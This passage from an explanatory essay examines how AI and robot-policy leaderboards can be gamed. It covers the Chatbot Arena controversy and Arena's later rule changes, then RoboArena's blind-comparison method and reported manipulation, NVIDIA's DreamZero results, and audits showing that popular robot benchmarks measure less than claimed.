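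That answers the complaint about scores, but Singh and colleagues also worried about data. A company that serves its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends to it. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Arena accused them of undercounting open models, which by its figures made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The study attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models whose weights are public but whose training isn't, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

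To test whether training on Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, using Arena conversations for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7%, and the 70% version won 49.9%.

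The widely quoted gain of "up to 112%" is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, a rise of 26.4 percentage points. Arena fairly objected that this isn't an increase in an Arena score and that no human voted, although past ArenaHard results had closely matched Arena's ranking. The experiment does show that a developer can train a model for the kind of prompt Arena users write. There was no sign of a general improvement, since the three copies' MMLU scores stayed between 64.4% and 66.5%, and the copy that had seen no Arena data scored highest.

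Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the organisers listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the scores of the models that remain. If visitors start asking more coding questions, a retired model that was good at coding cannot win those battles, but its old results still affect the scores of the models it once played. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear (88% to 89%) than proprietary ones (80%). Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of them in June 2025.

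Other researchers have shown that dishonest voters can rig rankings of this kind.

### Karpathy's alternative

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to the study by suggesting another ranking. In the post that Willison quotes, he expected that the Arena and the developers could "continue to iterate and improve", but he also wanted a source based on real use, "not toy problems or puzzles". He suggested OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between companies' models and ranks the models by how much text they process for its customers.

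Karpathy reasoned that these customers have run their own private tests and lose money if they choose badly. Each choice is in effect a vote on both ability and cost. He thought such a ranking could become "very difficult to game", though OpenRouter didn't yet have enough users or enough variety among them.

At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Willison used every day, ranked 20th on the Arena but first on OpenRouter for the month. Willison liked the OpenRouter list but noted that one very large customer could change it by switching models. Price also affects the OpenRouter ranking. A free version of a DeepSeek model was near the top, and a company willing to lose money could presumably raise its rank by giving its model away.

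### Arena as a company

The Arena began as a university project and is now a company. The Next Web (2026) dates the company to April 2025, the month of the Maverick affair, and names its founders as Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who were postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, and Ion Stoica, a professor there. The company raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. The investment firm Felicis and the University of California's asset manager led the January round, as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

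By October investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion. HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, and that annualised revenue was above $100 million, up from $30 million in January.

Some of that revenue comes from companies on the leaderboard. Arena's *FAQ* says it supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, software developers and "model labs". A 2026 TechCrunch headline connected this funding with Fan's slogan: *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena would pass Fan's test of neutrality because it has no language model to promote, but like Scale AI, it ranks its own customers.

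Arena has changed its rules in ways that deal directly with Maverick. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026, lets a developer get a score at launch for a model that is available only on Arena's site. The developer must confirm in writing that this is the model it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the released model differs from the one tested, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a developer choose the standing instructions for its public model during testing, but the October version no longer mentions this.

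Developers may still test several variants privately, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity, and may withdraw them. If a model was tested before release, Arena labels its score preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive. In April 2025 Arena had promised to require 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current rule covers more cases but does not say how many votes are enough. It also does not require Arena to publish the scores of abandoned variants or say how many there were. Singh and colleagues had put that reform first, and Willison had wanted it most.

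Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help improve those models. This is the kind of data that helped in the ArenaHard experiment.

Arena continues to find biases in its votes. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into blind battles partway through, and found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it corrected for both biases in the same way as it corrects for style.

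Some of its newer rankings rely less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on how well they carry out tasks, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. A language model judges one of the measures, how reliably the ranked model uses the command line.

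## Fan's position after the Arena was criticised, and his demands for robot testing

Fan does not appear to have commented publicly on Llama 4 Maverick, *The Leaderboard Illusion* or the Arena's rankings since April 2025. No one has reported him defending or retracting "You can't game democracy". He may have changed his mind or stopped following the subject once robots took up his time, but his silence isn't evidence for either.

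His later remarks on evaluation are mostly about robots.

### An "epic disaster"

In late December 2025, Fan posted three lessons from his year in robotics. According to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's Jim Fan* (2025), an English report that reads like a translation from Chinese, he called benchmarking in the field an "epic disaster". Companies didn't agree on robots, tasks, scoring, simulators or real-world setups. Each company made up a test when it had news to announce, then claimed the best result on it. Its video often showed the best of 100 attempts. Fan wanted the field to do better in 2026 and take reproducibility seriously.

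Suppose one company reports that its robot clears a table of plastic cups 90% of the time. Another reports that its robot, a different model, clears a table of glasses and cutlery 60% of the time. These figures don't show which company has the better policy, the software model that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

Testers have to let a robot policy act, either in a simulation or on a real robot, rather than just give it a list of questions with an answer key. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, from the robotics newsletter It Can Think!, explains that small errors build up as a robot moves and lead to different outcomes, while a good policy can recover from a partial failure.

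Wallstreetcn also reports that Fan contrasted robotics with language models, which have agreed standards such as MMLU and SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Fifteen months earlier, he had said gaming MMLU was easy enough to assign as homework.

Fan may have softened on flawed benchmarks, because a flawed test that everyone runs could look better than it did in 2024 to someone working in a field where nobody can compare results. But he may just have had a different complaint. In 2024 he asked whether readers could trust a score, and in 2025 he asked whether they could compare two scores. These complaints are compatible, since MMLU can be a common standard and still be easy to game.

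The rest of the post fits the second reading better. Fan also complained that vision-language models, which many robot policies are built on, were highly optimised for benchmarks such as answering questions about pictures, and that this training didn't suit robots. This suggests he had not come to trust static tests. Still, the phrase "consensus standards" is Wallstreetcn's, and one comparison in a translated summary is weak evidence.

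### RoboArena

A group of universities and NVIDIA had already built something like Chatbot Arena for robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) ranks policies through blind comparisons on real robots. NVIDIA researchers co-wrote the paper, but Fan did not.

An evaluator at one of the participating labs asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and provides only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator arranges objects in front of the robot and writes an instruction, such as "put the marker in the mug". After the first policy has tried the task, the evaluator returns everything as closely as possible to its starting position and runs the second. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. Every lab uses the same kind of robot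 arm, but the next comparison can involve a completely different task.

Chatbot Arena's basic Bradley-Terry model would treat the differences between these tasks as noise. RoboArena's version sorts comparisons into groups of tasks, t, and estimates the chance of a win as

P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ) · (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τₜ))

νₜ is the share of comparisons in a group, and τₜ is the group's difficulty. θ is a policy's general ability, and ψ is how much better or worse it does in that group than expected from its general ability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a number into a probability. For each group, the formula multiplies the chance that A succeeds by the chance that B fails. Nobody has to label the groups, because a program estimates all these values from the evaluators' preferences.

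Suppose A succeeds at a fairly hard task 80% of the time and B succeeds 50% of the time. A will succeed where B fails in 40% of comparisons, and B will succeed where A fails in 10%. On an easy task, where they succeed 99% and 95% of the time, A will succeed alone in only about 5% of comparisons, so the easy task rarely separates them even though A is better at both.

The first study covered seven policies and 612 blind comparisons, each between two policies, at seven academic institutions. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 runs in all. Atreya and colleagues then ranked all seven by average progress. The blind comparisons agreed with this exhaustive ranking better than a conventional test did, which used 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good result.

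This check somewhat favoured RoboArena, because the exhaustive ranking used the same tasks as the blind comparisons, while the conventional test used its own. It is good evidence that a lab can compare two policies at a time instead of running all seven, but weaker evidence that the evaluators chose tasks that matter outside a lab.

Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one of them, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently. Speed is useful in a robot, but apparent confidence may be more like the headings and bold text that swayed Chatbot Arena's voters.

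By July 2026 RoboArena had grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 policy runs, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). Other researchers had begun to use it as a reference, so robotics was starting to get the kind of common standard that Fan said it lacked. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues tested eight policies inside a video model instead of on real robots, and supported their method by showing that its scores correlated with RoboArena's at 0.989.

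### Manipulation of the robot ranking

Atreya and colleagues had warned that they hadn't tested RoboArena against dishonest evaluators. They also knew that developers might tune their policies to the ranking, but thought this was less likely in robotics while policies were still so limited.

In June 2026 Karl Pertsch, one of RoboArena's builders, reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" over the previous few weeks and said the organisers had taken steps to protect the ranking (*Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). The roboticist Chris Paxton adds that some teams volunteered to evaluate policies but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished (*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*).

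Paxton doesn't explain how that helped them. One possible explanation is that RoboArena developers run their policies on their own servers, so a team that was also an evaluator could notice when its own policy was in use. The test would then not be blind for that team, which could abandon a comparison that was going badly.

Unlike Chatbot Arena, RoboArena also gives evaluators a credit for each comparison, which they can spend on a comparison involving their own policy. This gives labs a reason to do slow, expensive work for free, but also makes many of the judges competitors.

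The leaderboard now marks models that have few comparisons. The mark indicates uncertainty and does not imply cheating. Paxton noted that Spirit, a policy from the Chinese startup Spirit AI, was competing for first place with this mark beside it.

### DreamZero

In February 2026, two months after his post, Fan's group announced DreamZero, which it built from a model that generates video (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*). Fan was one of four project leads. DreamZero predicts the next few moments of video together with the movements that would produce them. Fan had said in December that he was betting on this approach over the usual one, which adds robot movements to a model trained on pictures and text.

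NVIDIA got its main results on the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot. It chose ten tasks that resembled the training data and ten that didn't, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, and ran each task eight times in unfamiliar surroundings. DreamZero made 62.2% average progress on the familiar tasks, compared with 27.4% for the best conventional policy. On the unfamiliar tasks, it made 39.5%, compared with 16.3%.

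Fan had complained about results like these. His group chose the tasks, defined partial success and reported that its own model was the best. It also tested DreamZero informally on more than 100 further tasks and posted videos online, but viewers can't work out a success rate from the videos.

Ye and colleagues took more care than Fan's complaint suggests. They trained the rival policies on the same data and published the instruction and starting image for each AgiBot run. They released DreamZero's weights and code for running it on RoboArena and two simulated benchmarks, PolaRiS and Genie Sim 3.0. They also tested a version trained only on DROID, a public dataset from the kind of robot arm RoboArena uses. Outsiders could check that version more easily because NVIDIA had not yet released its AgiBot training data.

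By early June DreamZero was third on RoboArena with 1,763, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Spirit v1.6 had 1,924 and another NVIDIA policy, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, had 1,881. Third place is good evidence that DreamZero was a strong policy, though the ranking dates from about the time the organisers found manipulation.

Its advantage over particular rivals is less certain. NVIDIA's simulated benchmark, RoboLab, has 120 tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them down. The table compares RoboLab results with those from the DreamZero paper's 20 unfamiliar tasks on the DROID robot. π0.5 is a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.6 is an earlier NVIDIA policy.

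| Measure | DreamZero | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero paper, average progress | 49% | 33% | 31% |
| DreamZero paper, tasks completed | 22.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| RoboLab, tasks completed | 25.7% | 28.0% | 7.2% |

The DreamZero paper's completion rates come from only 40 attempts per policy. DreamZero succeeded nine times, GR00T five times and π0.5 three times, and the gap between nine and five could easily be luck. RoboLab used 1,200 attempts, and there DreamZero was far ahead of GR00T but slightly behind π0.5, although the paper alone would have led a reader to expect a clear win. Simulation may suit π0.5 better, and DreamZero did beat it on RoboLab's tasks that involve stacking, turning objects and understanding how to use them.

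RoboLab isn't neutral in Fan's sense either, because NVIDIA competes on it. Paxton considers it close to a "gold standard" because NVIDIA's staff run the tests and developers can't submit their own results. He was also unsurprised that NVIDIA's newest policy, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, was then in first place. It has since fallen behind ten others, so any advantage NVIDIA gets from running the tests can't be very large. DreamZero was 16th of 21 entries in early December.

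### Shared tests that measured too little

Fan's claim that roboticists agree on nothing was an exaggeration, at least for academic work. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm follows written instructions. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited LIBERO and four other popular simulated benchmarks.

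They first built a deliberately limited policy with about 90 million parameters, which couldn't read instructions and identified each task by a number. On three of LIBERO's four parts, it still came within one percentage point of the best published score, and on the fourth it scored 92.4% against a best of 98.8%. A high LIBERO score is therefore poor evidence that a robot understands language. The same approach failed on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks, where the limited policy scored 18.8% and the best published policy scored 79.2%.

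Fan's complaint that every team claims the best result is well founded. Jiang and colleagues write that new papers "almost always claim SOTA" (state of the art) on every benchmark they report. They then checked how many of these claims the published averages could support.

Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 trials and a new one in 490. If the new policy succeeded in every trial the old one did, plus five more, the improvement is statistically significant. If the two policies failed on entirely different trials, the new one did better in 15 and worse in 10, which could well be chance. Papers usually publish only the averages, so readers can't tell which happened. Jiang and colleagues calculated how large a gap must be to count as significant however the failures overlap.

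Only 19.8% of the claimed records passed on LIBERO, and 19.7% on SimplerEnv. The shares were higher on RoboCasa (53.3%) and RoboTwin 2.0 (73.7%), partly because fewer papers had used those tests and the scores were further apart. Many of the failed claims may still be true, but their papers didn't include enough evidence to prove it.

Policies had also adapted to narrow test conditions. In the usual version of CALVIN, which sets chains of five tasks, the blocks always start in the same positions. When Jiang and colleagues moved them to other positions within the range used in training, the policy X-VLA completed 3.14 tasks per chain, down from 4.17. Drawing fresh test cases under the official rules made little difference, so the policies had learned to rely on the blocks' usual positions rather than simply memorising the test cases.

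SimplerEnv had a problem closer to the practice questions Fan described in 2024. It lets developers train on any data they like. Jiang and colleagues trained one small policy for each task on demonstrations recorded in nearly the same conditions as the test. Together, these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. X-VLA, a model about 40 times the size of each policy, succeeded in 92.

NVIDIA makes similar criticisms on its developer site, warning that a policy trained and tested in the same simulated environment may only have memorised the setup. In November 2026 the company announced more open robot benchmarks built with partners, according to *Practice Makes Precise* on its blog (Docca, 2026).

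Robot tests are also beginning to saturate. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by late November. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now lead Playground's overall index, ahead of every policy designed for robots.
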